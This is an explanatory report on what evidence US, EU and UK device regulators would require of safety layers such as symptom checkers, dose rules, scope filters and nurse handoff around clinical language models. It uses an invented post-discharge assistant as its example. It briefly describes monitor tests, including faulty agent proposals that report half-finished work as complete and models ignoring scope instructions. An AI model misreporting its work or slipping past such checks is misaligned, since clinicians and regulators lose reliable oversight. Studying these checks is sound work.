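# What evidence medical device regulation would demand of safety layers on clinical language models

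## Medical device regulation and the safety layers around language models

Medical device regulation sets out what a manufacturer must show before selling a product meant to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, and what it must do once patients are using the product. It covers software as well as hardware, so a program that advises a patient about chest pain can legally be a medical device, just as a pacemaker is.

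Companies and hospitals now build such programs on large language models, which produce text by predicting it from patterns in very large collections of writing. They usually start with another company's general-purpose model, called the base model, and add filters, rules, checkers and human review. Each of these is a safety layer, meaning software or a procedure that blocks, corrects, restricts or escalates the model's inputs or outputs. Safety layers are also called "guardrails" or "governance wrappers". The base model, the layers, the instructions, the interface and the human reviewers together make up the finished device that the patient or clinician encounters.

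Much depends on the safety layers because they are the part of the product that the manufacturer can specify, test and keep unchanged, while it controls little of the model itself. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) noted in *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for its outside advisers, that general-purpose models are mostly not meant to be medical devices. A company that builds one into a product with a medical purpose is still responsible for the whole product. The briefing repeats a rule from older guidance on off-the-shelf software, that the manufacturer "generally gives up software life cycle control, but still bears the responsibility" for safe performance. The manufacturer may be unable to find out what data the model's developer used, or to stop an update.

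### An invented product: the discharge assistant

Suppose a company sells hospitals an assistant that answers messages from patients who have recently gone home. The product is invented, but its parts are ordinary. A patient writes that her calf has been swollen and warm since yesterday and asks whether this is normal after a knee operation. The company has bought in the base model that drafts the reply, and the model's supplier updates it on its own schedule. The company has added three layers:

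- an emergency-symptom checker, which screens each message before the base model receives it
- fixed dose rules, which compare any drug and dose in a draft reply with the patient's prescription and with set limits
- handoff to a nurse, who answers in place of the software when either of the other layers finds a problem

A device's intended use, which EU law calls its "intended purpose", is what its manufacturer says or shows it is for. Here, it is answering adults' questions about recovery in the weeks after discharge. A hazard is a potential source of harm. In the swollen calf example, the hazard is a reassuring reply, because the swelling may be a blood clot and the reply could keep the patient at home. The symptom checker is a risk control, a measure that makes this harm less likely. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the controls are in place, such as the risk from clots the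 checker misses.

Regulators distinguish two kinds of proof for software, verification and validation. Verification shows that the software meets its specification, for instance that the checker escalates every message on a list of test phrases. Validation shows that the finished device meets the needs of its users and patients. The checker could pass verification but fail validation if real patients describe a clot in words missing from the list.

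### What the layers take in and give out

*Safeguarding large language models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2025) defines a guardrail as an algorithm that takes in objects such as a model's input and output and determines whether and how to act on them to reduce risk. Clinical products also use layers run by people, such as a nurse's review, and layers that act on the request or the record instead of the text. Sorting layers by their inputs and outputs makes it clearer what a test of each would have to measure.

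| Safety layer | What goes in | What comes out | Example in care after discharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | The user's message, before the base model receives it | The same message, an edited one, or a block | A message about crushing chest pain never reaches the model |
| Output checker | The draft reply, often with the message and patient record | A reply released, corrected or withheld | A second model flags unjustified reassurance |
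| Retrieval from approved sources | The question | Passages from chosen documents, which go to the model with the question | The hospital's own wound-care leaflet |
| Fixed clinical rules | Structured values such as drug, dose or kidney function | Pass or fail, the same every time | A daily paracetamol limit |
| Scope limit | The request, set against the intended use | Permission or refusal | No answers about a patient's child |
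| Handoff | The case and the reason for passing it on | A clinician's answer | A nurse telephones the patient |
| Audit log | Messages, drafts, layer decisions, software versions | A record for later review | Staff reconstruct why a reply went out |

These layers need different evidence. A fixed rule gives the same result for the same values, so a tester can check it case by case. But the dose rules need a drug name and a number, which other software has to extract from a sentence. If that software reads "half a tablet" as one tablet, even a correct rule will check the wrong dose. Retrieval gives the model good text but doesn't guarantee that the model repeats it correctly. Handoff to a nurse who starts at eight doesn't protect a patient at three in the morning. An audit log doesn't prevent harm by itself, but without one the manufacturer can hardly investigate harm.

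Two rates matter for a filter or checker that has to judge language. The miss rate is the share of unsafe cases it lets through, and the false alarm rate is the share of safe cases it blocks or escalates. Suppose the discharge assistant receives 1,000 messages, 20 of them describing emergencies, and the checker has a miss rate and a false alarm rate of 5% each. It catches 19 emergencies and misses one, but it also escalates 49 of the 980 harmless messages. The nurse therefore receives 68 cases, fewer than a third of them real emergencies, so the safety argument also depends on her attention.

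A safety layer's detection rate or false alarm rate can mislead when reported alone. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier system of monitoring agents that intercepted all 162 attacks staged against it. A filter that blocks everything would also have intercepted all of them. Nobody had tested the system on harmless traffic, so its false alarm rate is unknown.

### Two designs from 2026

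Researchers have begun to propose complete layered architectures for clinical use. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (Xu, Bao and colleagues, June 2026), from a mainly Chinese hospital group, describes one such architecture and illustrates it with osteoporosis care. Its basic unit is the "skill", a clinical task packaged with its permitted inputs, exclusions, evidence and rules for human review. Guardrails check inputs, enforce hard clinical limits and require a clinician to confirm high-risk decisions. A registry holds a card for each skill and blocks any use outside the card. An orchestration layer moves the patient's case along predefined branches, so the language model does not freely determine the next step. An audit layer records versions, outputs, guardrail events and clinicians' actions.

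The design usefully requires every guardrail to have a defined trigger, response, owner and audit event. A warning banner would not meet that requirement. One of the nine skills, for patient education, closely resembles the discharge assistant. It may explain and advise but not manage emergencies, and it escalates when a patient reports severe pain or a new neurological deficit. How well it would do so is unknown, because the paper offers an architecture and no clinical results. Xu and colleagues generated no datasets or code for it, and they call the nine skills a specification. They also write that the harness cannot make an unvalidated model safe.

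ClinGuard, from a Duke University group that includes the former FDA commissioner Robert Califf, followed in October 2026 and goes further in having a working prototype. It governs coordination work such as placing a patient in a skilled nursing facility. A language model drafts a proposed action, for example a referral packet, but cannot carry it out. A separate component, the sentinel, passes the proposal through five gates in order: permissions and privacy, sources for every claim, institutional and insurer policy, completeness, and finally risk level and a named human owner. The sentinel then approves the proposal, demands a revision, or vetoes it and escalates to a person. If the sentinel cannot confirm which version of a policy applies, or cannot write to its log, the action does not proceed.

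Wu and colleagues tested the prototype on 200 proposals built from synthetic patients and 100 built from records in a hospital research database. They made five faulty copies of each proposal: one lacked a prerequisite, one cited an invented policy, one skipped a checkpoint, one relied on out-of-date patient data and one reported half-finished work as complete. An interception counted only if the right check fired on the faulty copy but not on the original. The sentinel caught 91.1% of the faults in the synthetic set and 87.4% in the hospital set. Most of the shortfall in the synthetic set came from missing prerequisites, where the score was 56.5% because originals that already lacked the same paperwork had set off the same check. The sentinel's checks took about a tenth of a second in transactions that lasted around 25 seconds.

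These are good engineering figures, but they are narrow in scope. The researchers derived the faults from the gates' own specification, and they say the results do not measure sensitivity to naturally occurring errors. No transaction in the test reached approval, so the test contains no example of a complete referral passing all five gates. The researchers have not evaluated clinical effectiveness or safety, and they plan a trial at Duke.

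Either design would also be difficult to carry over to the discharge assistant, because the assistant's product is the text itself. ClinGuard gives no clinical advice and treats text as an explanation of an action, and it can check that action against structured records. A layer checking a reply to a patient about her calf has to judge whether the wording is safe, and Wu and colleagues concede that inferences from free text remain probabilistic even in their own system.

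### Before and after sale in the United States

US law sorts devices into Class I, II and III, with tighter controls for higher risk. According to FDA's *Overview of Device Regulation*, manufacturers of devices in every class register their establishments, list their devices, follow labelling rules and report certain harms. They also run a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for designing, making and servicing their products. Review before sale depends on the class, and most Class I devices are exempt.

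Most Class II devices need 510(k) clearance. The manufacturer compares its device with a predicate, a similar device already legally on the market, and FDA determines whether the two are substantially equivalent. This comparison can still require extensive documentation. FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* reports that the average submission is over 1,000 pages, more than double the length in 2009. The pathway also requires a suitable predicate.

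De Novo classification serves devices of low to moderate risk that have no predicate. FDA decides whether general controls, alone or with special controls written for that type of device, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. FDA's *De Novo Classification Request* notes that once a device has been classified this way, later manufacturers may use it as their predicate. Later discharge assistants would therefore be compared with the first one classified through this route, including its safety layers.

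Premarket approval is the most demanding route and applies to most Class III devices. The manufacturer must demonstrate safety and effectiveness with clinical data, without relying on a predicate device. Few AI products have taken this route. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) counts about 1,450 authorised AI-enabled devices, most of them cleared through 510(k).

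After a device goes on sale, its manufacturer must report incidents in which it may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, along with certain malfunctions. Such reporting is part of postmarket surveillance, the collection and analysis of data on a device in use. FDA oversees recalls and can move a device type into Class III when new safety information justifies it. Significant changes to a device generally need a new submission, which is a problem for devices built on a base model that its supplier keeps updating. Congress eased this problem in 2022 by authorising the predetermined change control plan (PCCP), in which the manufacturer lists future changes and the tests for each, and FDA agrees to them in advance.

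### The CE mark, and Britain's reliance on it

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, the manufacturer classifies its own product, assembles technical documentation with a clinical evaluation, and declares that the device conforms to the law. For most devices in the lowest class, that declaration is enough. Devices in higher classes also need a certificate, which comes from a notified body rather than a central EU agency. A notified body is an organisation designated by a national authority to audit the manufacturer's quality system and examine its documentation. Once the certificate is issued, the manufacturer applies the CE mark and can sell the device throughout the EU. National authorities then monitor the market and receive reports of serious incidents, while the notified body carries out periodic audits. In Europe, therefore, the first organisation to decide what evidence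 a safety layer needs is a notified body that the manufacturer chooses and pays.

Britain relies heavily on this system. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates devices in the UK, and Great Britain has its own mark, the UKCA, but Jones Day's *The UK's MHRA Opens Public Consultation on Indefinite CE Mark Recognition* (2026) reports that around 90% of devices on the British market rely on CE marking. In Northern Ireland the EU rules apply directly. Great Britain was due to stop recognising CE marks on 30 June 2030, but Law's *UK government confirms indefinite EU CE mark recognition* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the government confirmed it would recognise them indefinitely. The change described in EconoTimes' *UK Plans Indefinite Recognition for Eligible CE-Marked Medical Devices* (2026) still needs legislation and parliamentary approval.

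The domestic route matters more for language models than one would expect from that 90%, because the MHRA wants to concentrate the UKCA on technologies new to any market, including AI as a medical device. A national commission on healthcare AI published its recommendations in September 2026. *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the government accepted all 44 the following month. Acceptance commits ministers to a direction, but manufacturers' legal duties stay the same until the rules change.

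### Which documents bind a manufacturer

The documents a manufacturer might consult about safety layers differ greatly in legal force. In the US, a statute passed by Congress defines what a device is and gives FDA its powers. The regulations FDA issues under that statute, such as those on reporting deaths and serious injuries, are also legally binding.

Standards from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are voluntary unless regulation makes them compulsory. FDA recognises many of them, and a manufacturer can declare conformity to a recognised standard to support part of its submission. Similarly, under EU law, a product that meets a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. Since 2 February 2026, FDA's quality regulation has incorporated ISO 13485, the international standard for device makers' quality systems, so US manufacturers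 must follow it.

Guidance sets out FDA's current thinking. FDA states in its guidance documents that they create no legally enforceable duties, and a company may propose another approach. In practice, manufacturers can use guidance to anticipate what reviewers will probably ask for, and a company that departs from it should expect to explain why. For example, the statute permits PCCPs, while guidance of August 2025 recommends what to put in one.

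A discussion paper that FDA published in August 2026 has less authority than any of these. It covers generative AI devices, whose models create new text, images or other content. Its ideas include a two-axis grid for rating risk and a "competency assessment" loosely modelled on the training of physicians, with benchmark tests first and clinical confirmation after. This is the closest the agency has come to describing how it might examine a clinical language model. The page that introduces the paper, FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no change of policy, and does not communicate even proposed expectations about the evidence in future submissions. FDA also leaves open whether it has the legal authority for the approaches in the paper. Comments closed on 19 October, and RAPS's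 *GenAI*, from a professional society for regulatory specialists, counts more than 500, with widely differing advice. The company behind the discharge assistant does not have to follow the paper's suggestions, and doing so would not assure clearance.

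## When a product with a safety layer is a medical device, and how risky regulators consider it

A manufacturer must give a device regulator evidence only if its product is a medical device. In both the US and the EU, that depends mainly on what the product is for, so device law can cover one product and not another built on the same base model. Safety layers can also affect whether a product counts as a device, and not always in the way the manufacturer wants.

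### The US definition and its exemptions

In the US, section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, as the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025) summarises it, makes AI a device if its purpose is to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease. FDA typically does not regulate AI used for administrative tasks such as scheduling and billing. To establish the purpose, FDA looks first at the manufacturer's claims, but its regulation also lets it consider the product's design and the circumstances of sale.

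The test applies to each function of a product separately. If the discharge assistant also gives out visiting hours, that is not a device function, and FDA may examine it only for its effect on the product's device functions. Telling a patient whether a swollen calf is normal after a knee operation does meet the definition, because it amounts to judging whether she has a complication.

The next step is to look for an exemption. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed five kinds of software function from the device definition: administrative support, encouragement of a healthy lifestyle, electronic patient records, the transfer or display of data, and some clinical decision support. The last is the one that matters most for language models. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA officials, set out its four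 criteria. The software must meet all of them:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal from a laboratory test or monitoring instrument.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health care professional, or gives that professional recommendations, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
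4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, instead of relying primarily on the software.

The discharge assistant fails because it addresses patients. FDA gives the example of a calculator that tells diabetic patients how much insulin to take, which is a device partly because its user is not a professional. The agency also seems ready to treat patient-facing language models as devices in practice. The Congressional Research Service reports that in March 2026 FDA gave a "breakthrough" designation to RecovryAI's generative AI application for patients.

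If the company also sold a version that showed its draft only to the nurse, that version would have a better chance of not counting as a device. Symptoms and discharge summaries both count as medical information under the guidance. But if a patient sends a photograph of her wound and the software analyses it, the function probably fails the rule on images. The source of the model's knowledge is another difficulty. FDA treats a report-writing tool as a device if it bases a diagnostic recommendation on information that nobody can trace to well-understood and accepted sources. Retrieving information from the hospital's approved documents would therefore help the company's legal case as well as improve the answers. FDA also recommends giving the clinician a plain-language account of the algorithm's development, data and validation. A company that bought its base model from a supplier may not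 have all of this information.

Urgency is the hardest obstacle to avoiding active regulation. FDA is concerned about automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion, which increases when they have no time to check it. In FDA's examples, software that sorts patients with chronic low back pain into a care pathway can escape active regulation, but software that does the same for acute back pain after an injury cannot. Software that analyses a patient's information to detect a life-threatening condition such as stroke or sepsis, and then alerts a clinician, is a device.

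The emergency-symptom checker closely resembles that last example. It also screens for a life-threatening condition, checking messages for signs of a blood clot and alerting a nurse. A company could therefore start with a drafting tool outside device law, add the checker to make the tool safer, and end up with a device function.

### What changed in January 2026

FDA published revised decision-support guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. It replaced a 2022 version that critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, had faulted for adding conditions with arguably no basis in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

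The main change is that FDA now intends to exercise enforcement discretion for software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets every criterion except the third. FDA still holds that such software fails the third criterion because it directs the clinician instead of supporting a decision. Faruq and Deoras give the example of software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

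Enforcement discretion is weaker than an exemption. The product is still legally a device, but FDA does not intend to enforce the requirements. The agency could reverse this policy by revising its guidance, while only Congress can change the statutory criteria.

Lawyers disagree about how much the revision changed. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, consider them more than minor and find it unusual that FDA issued them without seeking public comment. For language models, the size of the change depends on the user. A model that drafts one answer for a clinician now has considerably more room to fall outside device regulation. The revision changes almost nothing for software that addresses patients. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the page that introduces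 the guidance, states that existing device policies continue to apply to such software.

FDA revised its guidance on general wellness products on the same day. According to ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* (2026), the new version replaces the 2019 guidance and still leaves low-risk wellness products unregulated. An assistant that encourages people to walk more and sleep better can rely on this policy, but one that gives advice about symptoms after an operation cannot, because the statutory exclusion covers only lifestyle functions unrelated to diagnosing or treating a disease.

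### The EU definition and Rule 11

The EU's Medical Device Regulation also defines a device by its medical purpose, which can be prediction or prognosis as well as diagnosis or treatment. The manufacturer establishes the intended purpose in its label, instructions, promotional material and clinical evaluation. General-purpose software is not a device merely because a hospital uses it. The regulation has no counterpart to the US exemption for clinicians' decision support, as Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert (2025) also note in *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market*. The nurse's version of the assistant could therefore be outside active regulation in the US but need a CE mark in Europe.

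A safety layer can meet the EU definition of a medical device by itself. In *Snitem* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that prescribing software that uses a patient's own data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses is a medical device, even though it does not act in or on the body. The discharge assistant's fixed dose rules perform the same kind of check without using AI.

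Once software qualifies as a device, Rule 11 of the regulation usually determines its class. Software that provides information for diagnostic or therapeutic decisions falls into class IIa. It rises to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Most other software falls into class I, the lowest.

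Guidance document MDCG 2019-11, which a group of national regulators revised in June 2025, helps manufacturers apply the rule. It isn't binding, but notified bodies use it. It combines the patient's situation with the role that the software's information plays:

| Patient's situation | Information treats or diagnoses | Information drives clinical management | Information informs clinical management |
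|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Non-serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

A possible blood clot is a critical situation because a clot that reaches the lungs can kill. If the assistant sorts urgent messages from harmless ones, it drives the patient's care and belongs in class IIb. The company might argue for class IIa on the ground that the assistant only informs care. A notified body would choose class III if it regarded the reply as a diagnosis, or if it applied the wording of Rule 11 strictly, since a wrong decision could be fatal. All three classes require a notified body, but they differ considerably in how closely it examines the product.

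Under both the rule and the table, the risk class doesn't depend on how often the software is wrong, so making a symptom checker more accurate doesn't lower its class. Narrowing the intended purpose might lower the class, for example by limiting the assistant to wound-care questions from patients a nurse has already examined.

The guidance also allows a manufacturer to divide software into modules, and only those with a medical purpose need the CE mark. The manufacturer has to define the boundaries between modules and show that the combination is safe. An appointment-booking module could therefore go without the mark. The symptom checker would probably need it, because it determines which messages the clinical module answers.

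*Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* points out that under EU device law, providers are expected to define and estimate a product's risks in relation to a specific purpose, but a language model keeps its general capabilities even after a company has adapted it to one medical task. Safety layers are largely an attempt to restrict the model to that purpose from outside.

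### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 creates a second set of duties for "high-risk" AI systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that is covered by certain EU laws, including device law, and that must be assessed by an outside body. An assistant in class IIa or above meets these conditions. The Act separately lists triage of emergency healthcare patients as a high-risk use, which could cover the symptom checker regardless of its device class.

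Many of the Act's requirements, such as risk management and technical documentation, overlap with device law, and a notified body can examine both sets together. Others directly affect safety layers. High-risk systems must keep automatic logs, so an audit log becomes a legal requirement. The people overseeing these systems must be able to understand their limits, guard against automation bias and override their output. The Act defines a safety component to include a part that performs a safety function, so an AI output checker sold separately for use in a class IIa device might itself be high-risk.

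Under the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024, the high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses the Act lists, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest. A manufacturer needs to confirm which timetable is in force before planning a launch.

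In December 2025 the Commission also proposed revising device law. The revision would move medical devices to a different part of the AI Act's annex, so the high-risk requirements would no longer apply to them directly. The Commission could then introduce similar requirements through device law. The revision would also change Rule 11 so that some software falls into a lower class. These changes take effect only if the European Parliament and the Council adopt them, and until then the company has to classify the assistant under the current rule.

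### Who is the manufacturer in four arrangements

The discharge assistant is the simplest case because one company sells the model and the safety layers together. That company is the manufacturer of the whole product, and the layers need no classification of their own. FDA takes the same view in its discussion paper. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an account by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, quotes the paper as making "the final user-facing device" the object of evaluation.

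The law is least clear when a company sells the wrapper alone, for a hospital to fit around a model it has licensed. A filter for abusive language has no medical purpose, so it is not a device. Dose rules and a symptom checker do have a medical purpose, and in the EU they probably count as devices in their own right after the *Snitem* ruling. In the US, a dose check shown only to a nurse might fit the decision-support exemption, but the symptom checker probably would not.

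Both systems also regulate accessories, which are products that support a device. EU law defines an accessory by its use with one or more particular devices, but a wrapper advertised for any model is not tied to a particular device, and the model it surrounds may not be a device at all. A seller who advertises that the wrapper makes any model fit to advise patients has arguably given the combination a medical purpose, but the seller did not choose the model and cannot test every pairing. The hospital chose the model but may know little about the wrapper. No rule clearly settles whether the seller or the hospital is the manufacturer of the finished device.

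In the EU, a hospital that builds its own assistant may be able to use Article 5(5) of the Medical Device Regulation, which exempts health institutions from most of the regulation's requirements for devices they make and use themselves. The hospital must still meet the general safety and performance requirements and have an appropriate quality system. It may not transfer the device to another legal entity or produce it on an industrial scale. It must also justify why no equivalent device on the market meets its patients' needs, which could become difficult once a company obtains a CE mark for a similar assistant.

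US law has no equivalent article for hospitals. FDA exempts licensed practitioners from registration when they make devices solely for their own practice, but it is uncertain whether this exemption covers a hospital whose software answers thousands of patients. In 2025, a federal court in Texas struck down FDA's attempt to regulate laboratories' in-house tests as devices, reasoning that the tests are professional services. Hospitals may cite this ruling, but it is unclear whether a court would reason the same way about in-house software.

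Provider groups have urged FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports their argument that the tools' makers are best placed to evaluate them. This argument supports hospitals that buy a product, but it would make a hospital that has written its own prompts and filters responsible as the maker.

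In the fourth arrangement, the only safeguards are those a vendor builds into a general-purpose model, such as training it to urge emergency care for chest pain. Vendors generally stay outside device law by stating that their models are not for clinical decisions. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* notes that the public still increasingly uses these models for health decisions. Many patients may therefore depend on safeguards that no device regulator has examined. A vendor would have a weaker claim to be outside device law if it began to promote the model's ability to assess symptoms, but it is unclear how much promotion would be too much.

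A device manufacturer that buys such a model cannot simply rely on its safeguards either. FDA has suggested a voluntary master file, through which a model developer would give the agency confidential information that device manufacturers could refer to. Filing one would not authorise the model for any device use (Applied Clinical Trials, *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026).

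### Disclaimers and scope filters

A disclaimer that a product does not give medical advice does little to exempt it from device regulation when the rest of the product contradicts it, because the disclaimer is only one piece of evidence about the product's purpose. Freyer and colleagues examined a blood-pressure app with an estimated five million downloads. It opened with a health disclaimer and then offered a chatbot called "AI Doctor", built on GPT-4, in several specialist personas.

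The researchers tested the app with three invented cases, and two physicians assessed the replies. A user with chest pain that worsened on the stairs was told to book an appointment with a cardiologist, when the right advice was to seek immediate care. A user with chest pain and breathlessness after a long flight was told it might be jet lag, with no mention of a clot in the lungs. Three cases cannot establish an error rate, but Freyer and colleagues conclude that the app is a medical device because of its claimed medical purpose, whatever its error rate. They also listed 16 health applications based on language models that were on or close to the market in late 2024, and found none with device approval in the EU or US.

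A scope filter matters more than a disclaimer because it changes what the product does. If the discharge assistant answered only questions about parking and appointments, and passed every clinical message to a nurse unread, there would be a good case for treating it as administrative software. That case weakens if the filter also ranks the clinical messages by urgency, because ranking them is triage.

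The filter also has to work. The simplest kind is an instruction in the model's prompt. *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2024 preprint, published in a journal in 2025) tested such an instruction. The researchers told two popular language models to comply with FDA's guidelines on decision support, then asked for help across a range of clinical scenarios. Despite the instruction, the models readily produced the kind of output that would make them devices. The researchers see free text as the underlying difficulty because it is hard to confine to what the guidance allows.

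The study shows that an instruction alone can fail, but it tested models from 2024, so it doesn't show how often a current model would fail to follow one. It also didn't test a separate filter that checks the model's output. Legal and clinical safety also conflict. FDA's criteria for non-device software exclude specific advice in urgent situations, but a person describing an emergency needs that advice. A product designed to stay outside device law would have to hand such cases to a human quickly, because simply declining to answer could be dangerous.

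It is unclear how often a filter can fail before the product becomes a device. Intended use depends on purpose, so an occasional clinical answer probably isn't enough. A manufacturer that keeps selling the product while knowing that its filter regularly fails would find it harder to argue that the product isn't a device. Manufacturers would therefore want to know the filter's miss rate for clinical questions, although no device regulator reviews that figure before sale if the product really is outside device law. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) asks FDA to confirm that safeguards do not by themselves settle whether a function is a device. If FDA did so, a company couldn't avoid device regulation just by adding a filter, and FDA couldn't treat the filter as proof of a medical purpose.

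### FDA's two axes of risk

For products that are devices, FDA's discussion paper suggests rating risk by how independently the function acts (the activity axis) and how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes four positions on the activity axis. The right-hand column below applies them to the discharge assistant and possible extensions of it.

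| Position | Example from FDA's paper | Discharge assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Informational, non-directive | A cardiovascular risk score | Sends the hospital's leaflet on stitches |
| Informational, action-directing | A strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care | Tells the patient to have her calf examined today |
| Action-taking, supervised by a professional | A prescription or order set under supervision | Prepares a scan request for a doctor to approve |
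| Action-taking, fully autonomous | Antibiotics for confirmed strep throat, prescribed without a clinician | Orders the scan itself |

In its present form the assistant is informational, but its most important replies direct the patient's actions, including the reassuring ones. "This is normal, keep resting" steers her away from care as surely as an urgent warning sends her towards it. FDA would judge a reply by its substance, and Innolitics reports that adding "talk to your doctor" would not make a directive reply less directive. The agency would also consider how a realistic conversation develops, since one that starts with general information can drift into telling the patient what to do.

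On the other axis, the calf question belongs near the severe end. FDA places high on the scale advice about whether to go to an emergency department with chest pain, and places advice about hydrocortisone for poison ivy low. It also suggests that patient-facing functions may deserve a higher rating, because patients are less able to recognise a mistake. Under the paper's approach, an assistant that sent everyone to hospital would also be causing harm, because it would alarm people unnecessarily.

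*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the two axes with the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risk. On this view, harm becomes more probable as the software acts more independently, because fewer people can catch an error. A safety layer such as a symptom checker makes a wrong reply less likely, but it leaves the assistant in the same cell because it changes neither the type of reply nor the damage a wrong one would do. A nurse who approves every reply before it goes out could change the cell, because she can stop an error from reaching the patient. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that the consequences axis should account for such a reviewer and that person's qualifications.

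Critics mostly accept the two axes but find them incomplete. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) makes three complaints. The grid does not help a developer determine whether its product is a device. FDA says that the evidence needed could increase with risk, but does not state how much scrutiny each region of the grid would bring or relate the grid to Classes I, II and III. The EU's table shows that a regulator can attach classes to a similar pair of axes, although the discharge assistant's uncertain place in that table shows that a product's class can still be disputed.

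The Chamber argues that the grid should guide only risk management and evidence, not assign classes, because the statute already governs classification and the route to market. It also wants objective criteria and worked examples for placing a product, since two manufacturers could now describe the same assistant differently. It worries that sharp boundaries between cells might lead companies to design their products around the boundaries instead of the risks.

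The discharge assistant's manufacturer can reasonably argue that its product is "action-directing, severe", but the grid doesn't specify how many test cases that category requires or whether it requires a prospective clinical study. The manufacturer can learn more from existing device classes and precedents, such as the 510(k) clearance that the company UpDoc obtained in December 2025 for a narrow, clinician-supervised function.

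The standard of comparison is also in dispute. ATA Action, which lobbies for telehealth providers, endorses the two axes but wants FDA to compare a device with the care patients would realistically get without it. Pennic (2026), in *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*, reports the group's argument that patients in rural and underserved areas can otherwise wait months or get no care at all. This comparison would favour the discharge assistant at a hospital where nobody answers patients' messages at night, but the assistant would have to measure up to the nurse at a hospital that has one on the telephone around the clock.

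## Hazard analysis with a safety layer as a risk control

Once a product counts as a device, its manufacturer must work out how it could harm someone and what will prevent that. Manufacturers usually follow the risk management standard ISO 14971, whose current edition (ISO, 2019) passed its latest periodic review in March 2025. Because a safety layer is a risk control, the manufacturer must state which harm the layer prevents, prove that it does so, and look for any harm it causes.

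US manufacturers must meet the risk management requirements of ISO 13485, as Lenz (2026) explains in *QMSR Town Hall Discusses Risk, Design, and Culture of Quality*. But NSF, a certification and consulting organisation, says FDA has confirmed that ISO 14971 itself is not compulsory and that manufacturers need not score risks numerically. In Europe, Annex I of *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), the Medical Device Regulation, legally requires a documented risk management system. In *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*, van Vroonhoven, the convener of the ISO 14971 working group, finds no difference in content between that requirement and the standard's 2019 edition.

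There is no official guidance yet on applying the standard to language models. In June 2026 ISO (2026) published a specification on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning, but it excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI. The published scope of the August 2025 draft, ISO (2025), had no such exclusion. NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026) calls the exclusion "leaky", since language models are a form of machine learning, and expects makers of hybrid products to decide for themselves which parts the specification covers and to justify that decision. The discharge assistant is such a hybrid if its symptom checker is an ordinary classifier. Its manufacturer can still use the specification's table of hazards, which includes overtrust, but cannot cite the specification as covering the language model's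 replies.

### From intended use to residual risk

ISO 14971 has six steps: a plan, risk assessment, risk control, evaluation of the overall residual risk, a review before sale, and the collection of information from production and use. The plan contains the criteria for acceptable risk, because a company that wrote them later could measure its symptom checker and then declare the result good enough. Many companies use a chart of probability against severity, although van Vroonhoven warns that a chart alone does not amount to criteria. Neither the standard nor the EU regulation sets an acceptable number of deaths per million conversations. Lenz points out that FDA's discussion paper also leaves out how a manufacturer should write the design requirements from which acceptance criteria for a generative device would come.

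Risk assessment begins with the intended use, which covers the medical condition, the patients, the users and their surroundings, and how the device works. The manufacturer then considers reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use it did not intend but could predict from ordinary human behaviour. A patient might treat the discharge assistant as an emergency line at night, or her husband might use her account to ask about his own chest pain. EU law also requires the manufacturer to consider users' knowledge and medical condition when reducing the risk of use errors. People just home from an operation may be in pain or drowsy from opioids, so their messages may be vaguer than the ones a developer would invent.

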